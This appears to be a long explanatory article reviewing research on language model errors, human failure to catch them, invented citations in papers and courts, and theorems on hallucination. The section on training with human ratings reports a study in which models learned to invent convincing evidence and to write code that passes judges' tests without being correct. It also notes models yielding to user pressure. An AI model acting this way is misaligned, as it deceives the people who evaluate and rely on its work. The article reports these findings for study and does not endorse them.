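Zhou and colleagues then showed model outputs to volunteers, who marked each one correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The volunteers typically marked 10% to 40% of the wrong answers correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. They often recognised that a question was hard but still approved a wrong answer to it. Model errors and human oversights were both rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which take seconds to check. Most of the volunteers were not experts, so specialists would probably miss fewer errors on the science questions.

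The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, both of which greatly affect performance on arithmetic. More generally, some apparent failures on easy questions may be errors in the test itself. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked a set of simple benchmarks by hand. On four of them, about 90% of the recorded errors came from bad labels or badly written questions. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. So the finding that models fail on some easy questions still held in early 2025, but with far fewer errors than the raw scores implied.

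### The jagged frontier

This mismatch is usually called the "jagged frontier". A model does some very hard tasks well but fails to do some easy ones well, so a user can't infer its performance on one kind from its performance on the other. The name comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts for it.

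On 18 realistic consulting tasks that GPT-4 could handle, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's capabilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Many of them followed the model to a wrong answer even though they were professionals working in their own field. But the experiment had only one such task, so it measures how much misjudging the model can reduce accuracy, not how often people misjudge it in ordinary work.

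Models don't predict well which questions they will get wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10 without solving them. They recognized the very hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks barely predicted whether they would succeed. The researchers also added irrelevant details to the tasks, which hurt performance most where the model had been most confident.

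### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Researchers at Google have tested the strongest current models on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Four people tried one question from each family without tools, and the team kept the family only if at least three of them got it right. They typically needed about a minute.

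The team also kept a question only if at least one of the models they used while writing the test got it wrong. This makes the error rates higher than they would be for a random sample of easy questions. But 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not selected against them.

Each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, with four tries at each of the four variants in a family. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four randomly drawn tries are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. One wrong answer in six reduces that chance to 5/15, or a third. The family's score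 is the product of these chances for its four variants. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

Much of the drop comes from requiring every try to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 tries in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because errors are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time with one try and 97.9% with the best of four, so it missed the same questions almost every time. Weaker models were less consistent, and across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

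Failures did not spread to similar questions, which makes even repeatable errors harder to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one (in 61% to 85% of cases) and answered the other three correctly all six times. A user who sees a model get three examples of a task right therefore learns rather little about whether it will get a fourth right.

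Other models' errors are a better guide to which questions a model will get wrong. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, against 11 for the other three variants combined. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* similarly reports that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest items. This does not help a user much, because it makes a second model a weak check on the questions where a check is needed.

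In this test, models tended to do better on the kinds of questions that people found harder. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions and most accurate on questions about images. The models had the opposite order, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty did predict errors, but they compared easy sums with hard ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of questions, such as mathematics and images. Choosing questions because models had failed them could also have distorted the pattern.

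A single person got only 90.8% of the final questions right, which is below the best models' rate on one try. The team attributed nearly all the human errors to slips, and nobody measured how often a person would get 16 in a row right. The results are stronger evidence that models fail on different questions from people than that models fail more often.

In the data, the clearest sign that a model will get a question wrong is that the question includes an image. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and most of these were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model classified the errors, and classification by a second model gave 72%. Since 58% of the questions included an image, wrong answers were at least about twice as common on those as on text-only questions. Extra reasoning before the answer barely helped with vision. When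 the team turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for 16 correct answers in a row fell by 42 points on mathematics but by only 3 on vision.

### News and changing rules

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers questions closer to what people actually ask. The charity put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

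Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The errors followed a pattern. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations. Both mistakes can mislead people about what they are entitled to.

The answer could also depend on when somebody asked. Full Fact recorded a handful of clear cases in which a model's answer changed materially over time or with the wording of the question, including one in which the model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. An outsider can't tell why an answer changed. The program may have picked different tokens, a search may have returned different pages, or the developer may have updated the model. A person who asks only once can't know whether the answer is the usual one. Twenty-two questions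 are too few to give a reliable rate of such failures, but repeating them daily exposes a kind of error that a single test run would miss.

In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and AI-generated images. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so a published correction was not enough to prevent errors.

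The language of a question also affects how likely a model is to get it wrong. Stanford HAI, a research institute, audited six chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia cited most often. A user asking in Hindi about yesterday's local news is therefore much more likely to get a wrong answer than one asking in English about a settled fact, even if both questions are equally simple.

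### Facts that a model can state but does not use

Errors about rare or recent facts suggest that a model lacks those facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for errors with another cause. Their benchmark, TrapQA, has two parts, and the models answered both without web search.

For the first part, the team paired similar scientists and wrote a description that broadly fitted both, then added one fact that ruled one out. The model had to say whom the description fitted. In a simplified example, the model chooses between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". It may still pick Einstein, because special relativity and Einstein appear together so often in the training text. The team also asked the model about the deciding facts separately.

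Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the version that gave only the candidates' names. In many of the wrong cases, the model stated the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately but failed to apply them when choosing between the candidates.

The second part contains 500 everyday choices. A well-known example of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

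Hu and colleagues explain both parts with a simple model of competing associations. Let π<sub>s</sub> be how often the misleading association occurs in the training text, and π\* how often the right one does. If the misleading path produces its answer with at least as much confidence as the right path, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least roughly π<sub>s</sub>/π\*. For example, if the training text associates short distances with walking 100 times as often as it associates car washes with driving, the language model recommends walking.

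The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. But the prompt's effect on that balance is a large part of what needed explaining, and a model that gets 97.5% of the questions about scientists right is plainly using the prompt. The experiments are stronger than the theorem. They show that some errors occur when a model has stored a fact but fails to apply it, so testing its knowledge of a subject won't reveal all of them.

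Humanity's First Exam reports the same kind of mistake. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or had accepted a false premise. A question can be risky because it closely resembles a very common one, which complicates the advice to trust models on familiar topics.

False premises also turn up in ordinary use. The consumer group Which? tested chatbots on everyday money, legal and travel questions. In one question, it deliberately gave the allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reported that ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

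### Wording and conversation

If a model can store a fact and fail to use it, its accuracy should depend on how a question is phrased. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". They found that post-trained models were more consistent across the 15 phrasings than base models, though pockets of variation remained at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings did better on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a prompt that worked on a difficult question could do worse on simple ones.

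Newer models are more consistent, but some much more than others. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models close variants of the same instruction and counted a success only if the model followed all of them. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96% on the ordinary measure to 88% on the strict one. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%. The two models look fairly similar on an ordinary leaderboard, but users would find Qwen3-32B much less reliable.

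Earlier messages in a conversation also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They insisted on a false answer until the model adopted it, then asked again. With the whole argument still in the conversation, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases. When they replaced the history with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it was right in 42. The model still had the fact, but the conversation had made it harder to retrieve.

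That result comes from a very small model. The same comparison showed no statistically reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the study, and larger Qwen models gave in to the pressure less often than smaller ones. Starting a new conversation after an argument takes little effort and may help, but there is little reason to expect the same gain from a frontier model.

Even with identical wording, a model's results can vary between runs. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed outright on at least one run, so a single trial could have placed them among the best.

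### How much warning a user gets

Rarity, recency, images and false premises all still predict errors in 2026, but users can recognize only some of them in advance. An image is easy to notice, but it is a weak warning because most answers about images are right. Suppose a model gets 3% of answers wrong on a mix of questions like Kelly and colleagues', and images double the risk. The model would be wrong on about 1.9% of text questions and 3.8% of image questions. A user who checked every answer about an image would check around 26 answers for each mistake found, and would still miss more than a quarter of all the mistakes.

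Users can recognize recency as a risk when they know that something changes regularly, such as a tax allowance. They are much less likely to recognize it when a rule changed last month, and they may be asking in order to find out about the change. With rarity, users can see how famous the subject is but not how often the particular fact appears in the training text. False premises are the hardest of the four to recognize, because the person who holds one doesn't know it is false. For example, a saver who asks what to do with £25,000 doesn't know that the limit is £20,000.

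These signs are more useful to an organisation than to an individual reader. A company that handles thousands of questions can send the ones with images to staff, attach a current rulebook to those about entitlements, and measure whether errors fall. A reader with one answer can only be more or less suspicious of it. None of the four signs would have singled out the spatial question that 15 of 18 models failed, because the three related questions looked just as risky and the models nearly always got them right.

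## Can readers tell the wrong statements from the right ones?

Even when nothing in a question suggests that the answer will be wrong, a reader may notice hesitant wording or a step that doesn't follow in the answer, or may look a statement up. In experiments, people are bad at spotting errors when they have only the text. Published papers and court filings suggest that people often don't look things up, even when doing so would take seconds.

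### Judging an answer from its text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answer was to be right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini and had to judge the answers without looking anything up. Each participant rated 40 answers and could see the model's explanation, but not the probability the model gave the answer. The team chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong.

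The study's main measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The figure was 59% to 60% for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, and 75% to 78% for the models' own confidence, which the team calculated from token probabilities.

PaLM 2 got half of its questions wrong. If we assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a reader who checked the half of the answers they trusted least would find about 57% of the errors. Checking half at random would find 50%, and checking the half in which the model had least confidence would find about 68%. The text therefore gave readers almost no help in finding errors, although the model's own confidence, which its explanation didn't convey, was a somewhat better guide.

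Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the set was picked to include many doubtful answers, and people who are used to a chatbot being usually right will trust those answers too much. It doesn't so easily explain why people were worse than the model at ranking the same answers by how likely they were to be right.

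In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the measure above, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the barest.

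In the multiple-choice groups, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. Most were not experts, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Programmers who could run the code

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written by the chatbot. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) attribute the ban to the amount of misinformation in those answers and how easily it can mislead users. Their study tests for both problems.

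They put 517 questions from the site to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and labelled the answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Some answers were mostly wrong, while others had only a few wrong lines. The wording did little to help readers spot the errors. In a larger sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT used tentative words about 10% less often than the people who had answered on the site, who often wrote things like "I guess".

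Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They had far better ways to check the answers than the participants in the trivia study. All of them ran some of the code, and seven searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation. They still missed 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors.

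These programmers noticed some difference in quality, on average rating the human answers 4.4 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2. The errors they missed were mostly slow to check, for example because checking meant reading long documentation. When the researchers asked why they had missed an error, seven mentioned the clear and thorough explanations and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missing errors, but with 12 people and 56 pairs of answers, they could easily have missed a real link.

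If both rates had applied on Stack Overflow, about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers would have been wrong but looked right to a programmer who checked them. The site relies on volunteers to read and vote on answers, so the ban was reasonable at the time. But the figures are for GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes.

### Whether training on ratings makes errors more convincing

Post-training could make errors harder to notice. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this method rewards both equally.

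Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this on two small models. One answered two-choice questions about stories and argued for its answer. Its reward came either from a general reward model, built from users' preferences between chatbots, or from one trained on ratings of arguments about these stories. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because people in their pilot study typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

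They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers and ten students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
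| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, and judges noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the judges' own tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58% of the full set.

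Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to 482. Using GPT-4o to check, Chandna and colleagues estimated that this left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough text to answer them. The reward models were given none of the story, so training could only teach the model to make its answers sound correct.

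Chandna and colleagues reran the first of the three set-ups with a newer model, the full stories and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but it also didn't gain reward by becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two set-ups, though they found that the program also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team argued that limiting the information was realistic because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

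The judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers, and the critics do not dispute that training on people's approval can create an incentive to mislead them. But the experiment is weak evidence about how commercial models are trained, because its rewards for the story answers could not depend on the truth. A control run by Wen and colleagues supports this criticism, since the model's errors misled people far less often when it was rewarded for correct answers.

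### Invented references in scientific papers

Participants in all these experiments knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. In ordinary work, people have other things to do. Reference lists are the best place to see which mistakes they miss, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each cited title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. These searches miss some genuine references because the source is obscure or the software misread the title. The team therefore used the rate of missing titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to language models.

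By August 2025 that excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections for 2025. They think the true number is higher, because they counted only titles that don't exist, not real titles with false details. The method estimates a total and cannot prove that any particular reference is invented. But the excess was larger in papers and fields with more signs of language model writing, which supports attributing it to language models.

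The invented references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be found rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half could not be found rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, these shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points, so badly contaminated papers were more common there. The pattern resembles the mix of right and wrong statements within a model's answers, but it also depends on authors, who combine a model's suggestions with references they already know and sometimes remove the fakes they notice.

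Later checks removed few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, but moderators don't normally audit reference lists and probably rejected these papers for other faults. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had missing titles in their reference lists with the versions later published in journals, and 85% of the invented references were still there. Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no steady trend in between.

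These references are hard to spot by reading. Where the named authors were real people, they tended to be prominent, with 58% more citations than authors named in comparable genuine references. A plausible title under a well-known name gives a reviewer no reason for suspicion. But searching for the title online exposes most of these references immediately, so their survival shows that authors, moderators and reviewers didn't search. It is evidence of careless checking at least as much as of undetectable errors.

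Searching for a cited paper is becoming a less dependable way to check a reference. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for papers that do not exist. Someone who searches hastily may take the entry as confirmation. Asking a language model is not a reliable alternative. In *GhostCite* (2026), another large audit of references, researchers asked 13 models whether citations were valid. The models did worse than chance, answering correctly 38% of the time on average.

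Professional firms also let such errors through. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes them in a publication by one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have stronger reasons to check citations, since an opposing lawyer gains from finding a false one. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions involving material invented by AI. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a case normally counts only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, so an opponent's accusation alone is not enough. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

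The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and reports that Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, because Charlotin seems to be still adding older cases. The database grew by 879 cases after mid-May, but only about 700 cases date from that period if the second quarter's cases were evenly spread.

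The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found "acts of conscious avoidance" and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The invented cases may have fooled the lawyers at first, but one search in a proper legal database would have shown that they didn't exist. The lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

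Most cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They cannot easily judge a legal citation from experience, and many turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

The database contains only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show what share of invented cases judges and opponents miss. A rise or fall in the count may partly reflect how hard people are looking. Charlotin doesn't consider the total large, given how many cases courts handle.

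Searching for the case name doesn't catch other errors, because the case is real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. The defendants complained that the brief contained invented quotations and legal rules. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised it with AI without verifying the citations. They filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. To catch those, a reader has to open each decision and understand it. Zhao and colleagues believe that the equivalent in science, a real paper cited for something it doesn't say, is more common than the invented titles they counted.

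### Careless speech

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford called errors of this kind "careless speech" in their 2024 paper *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They used the term for output that is plausible, confident and apparently helpful but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. Unlike lying, careless speech requires no intent to deceive. They argued that each mistake is too small for anyone to bother correcting, but that over time the mistakes degrade what a society knows. They proposed that the law should require developers to make models more truthful.

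Whether subtle errors do more harm than blatant ones depends on how many of each readers miss and how much damage each one does. Suppose readers catch 95% of blatant errors and 60% of subtle ones, roughly the share Kabir's programmers caught. Out of 100 errors of each kind, they miss 5 blatant ones and 40 subtle ones. The subtle errors then do more harm in total if a blatant error does less than eight times as much damage as a subtle one.

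The audit of references supports the first half of this argument, since thinly spread errors survived moderation and peer review. Nobody has measured how much damage each error does. An invented reference attached to a true sentence may mislead hardly anyone, while a false account of a legal precedent could cause someone to lose a case. The argument is plausible for errors that people repeat and build on, and weaker for the many that nobody uses.

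### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

As models improve, readers will see fewer mistakes, and research on other kinds of monitoring suggests they will also catch a smaller share of those that remain. One reason is that people supervising a machine that nearly always works pay less attention to it, especially when they have other tasks. Psychologists call this automation complacency. It can be a sensible use of time, but it leaves people unprepared for the occasional failure.

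People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment published in 2005 and modelled on baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare.

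Readers of language models are probably prone to complacency too, but the experiments described here don't test it. In all of them, roughly a third to two thirds of the outputs were wrong. A proper test would give different groups the same errors among different numbers of correct answers and compare how many errors each group caught. The consultants in Dell'Acqua's experiment may have been complacent when they followed GPT-4 to a wrong answer on a task beyond its abilities, but the experiment did not vary how often the model failed.

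Even a strong effect probably wouldn't cancel the benefit of better models. In Wolfe's experiment, searchers missed a tool in 3.5% of all images when tools were common and in only 0.3% when they were rare. For text, Kabir's figures imply that in about 20% of cases, GPT-3.5's answer was wrong and a programmer didn't notice. If a newer model is wrong in 5% of its answers, fewer errors will go unnoticed even if nobody catches any. The harm could still grow if people responded by giving the model more important work and dropping the other checks that used to catch its mistakes.

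### Readers who do better

Readers with a good source and enough time can separate true claims from false ones fairly well. The annotators who checked biographies against Wikipedia for Min and colleagues mostly agreed with each other. Time matters as much as the source. Wen's judges had the story in front of them and still accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers, because three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. The correct answers to those same questions came from groups of people who had read the stories without a time limit. Checking an answer this carefully takes far more work than generating it.

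It is less clear whether expertise helps readers spot errors. Specialists who tried Galactica in 2022 quickly found mistakes in their own fields, and most of the volunteers who approved wrong answers in the study by Zhou and colleagues were not experts. In the reference audit, senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers without them. Experienced researchers may notice when they don't recognise a title they would expect to know. But they may also use language models less, or have more co-authors to catch mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues did find lower rates of invented references in papers by larger teams. Kabir's study of programmers and Dell'Acqua's study of consultants show that people can miss errors in their own field when checking is slow or the answer is well argued.

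Readers also judge answers better when the wording shows how doubtful each answer is. Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and participants adjusted their trust accordingly. The team then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's own confidence. In that subset, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations. The team selected these ratings from existing data rather than running a new trial with matched wording, but the improvement appeared with all three models.

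Knowing when the model was probably wrong did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to find the right answer. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the right one.

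## Must a model trained to predict text state some falsehoods?

Several mathematical results published since 2023 imply that a model trained only to predict text must state some falsehoods. They hold for any network design, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The best known result relies on a much older method for estimating how much a sample has left out.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

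Suppose the training text states somebody's birthday 1,000 times. A hundred well-known people are mentioned eight times each, for 800 mentions, and another 200 people are mentioned once each. The singleton rate in these theorems is the share of mentions that come from people who appear only once, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This differs from the share of people who appear only once, which is two thirds (200 of 300).

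The next birthday from the same source has about a 20% chance of belonging to somebody new, according to the Good–Turing estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

To see why, suppose one of the 1,000 mentions is removed at random. The chance that its person appears nowhere in the other 999 is exactly 20%, because that is true only of the 200 people who appear once. A new mention has nearly the same chance of naming someone absent from the sample, so the singleton rate estimates this probability, which statisticians call the missing mass. The estimate works for any pattern of frequencies and gets more precise as the sample grows.

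The number of people who appear once matters because it indicates how much else is missing. Those people are not themselves the problem, since a model could memorise all 300 of their birthdays.

### Why a good predictor has to guess

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied this estimate to language models. Their theorem covers what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't work out a stranger's lunch or birthday from a rule, but it can work out that 17 is less than 124,398 without having seen that statement before.

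A base model learns to imitate its training text. In the example above, about one birthday statement in five in future text will be about somebody new, so a model that imitates the text well will also write about new people a fifth of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, so it can only guess one of 365 dates and will be right once in 365 tries. About 19.95% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

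The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 300 birthdays it has seen. But it would then be a poor predictor, because it would give no probability to statements that make up a fifth of real text. It would also be miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that a model produces with the same probability, and they call the model calibrated if the statements in each group appear in real text with that probability, on average. This differs slightly from the usual definition because it compares the model's probabilities with how often people write something, not with how often it is true. Miscalibration is the total probability that would have to move to make the two match, which is 20% for the model that only repeats birthdays.

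The exact result allows for a small probability δ that the training sample is unusual. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e<sup>−s</sup>/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *s* measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones, with at most e<sup>−s</sup> true statements for every false one. The last term, which allows for chance variation in the Good–Turing estimate, is only about 0.6% at 99% confidence with a million documents.

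The third term can be much larger. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at 99% confidence the term is 300/364, or 82%. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20% leaves a negative number, so this version of the theorem gives no guarantee about birthdays. It works better for statements that can be wrong in many more ways. If a post about lunch can combine any of 1,000 foods with any of 1,000 restaurants, the term shrinks to 0.03%.

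The theorem also makes several simplifying assumptions.

| Assumption | How real text and use differ | Likely effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each document states at most one fact | Most documents state many | Possibly fewer |
| All facts in the training text are true | Some are false | More |
| False statements far outnumber true ones | A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer | The bound weakens |
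| Nothing hints at which unseen statements are true | People have habits, such as eating the same lunch every day | Fewer |
| Documents are independent samples from an unchanging world | Text contains duplicates and goes out of date | Mixed |
| The model writes without a prompt | People ask it questions, some of them misleading | Often more |

Kalai and Vempala chose most of these to make the model's task easier, so that any remaining errors could not be blamed on bad data or odd questions. But the first and fourth could make the theorem too pessimistic. Kalai and Vempala concede that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case their bound would not apply.

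They also show that the bound could not be much higher. They describe a model that memorises every fact in its training text. It picks an unseen statement at random with a probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise repeats a memorised fact. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its share of false statements is no higher than the singleton rate. It would be useless as a chatbot, but it shows that a calibrated model need not do noticeably worse than the bound.

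The minimum rate of falsehoods depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that nobody mentions again, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false. The title of a scientific paper, by contrast, usually appears in many places, including other papers, indexes and its authors' web pages. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-documented errors of language models. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the networks may lack the capacity to store so many titles, which better design could fix. They also note that looking facts up in a database would help even if the database contained only the training text.

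### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship on models small enough to control completely. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. As it rose, the share of false records that the models produced increased roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem permits this share to be lower than the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

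The trend matches the theorem's prediction, though missing facts are probably not its only cause. Because a bigram model is weak, it can join one film's actor to another film's director even if both films were in its training data.

Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models on invented biographies and deliberately made the models less calibrated. For the smallest, T5-small, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. False statements fell by about 40%, and the model remained about as accurate at completing prompts such as a name followed by "birthday is". The repetition made the model overconfident about the biographies it had seen most, so it produced uncertain statements less often.

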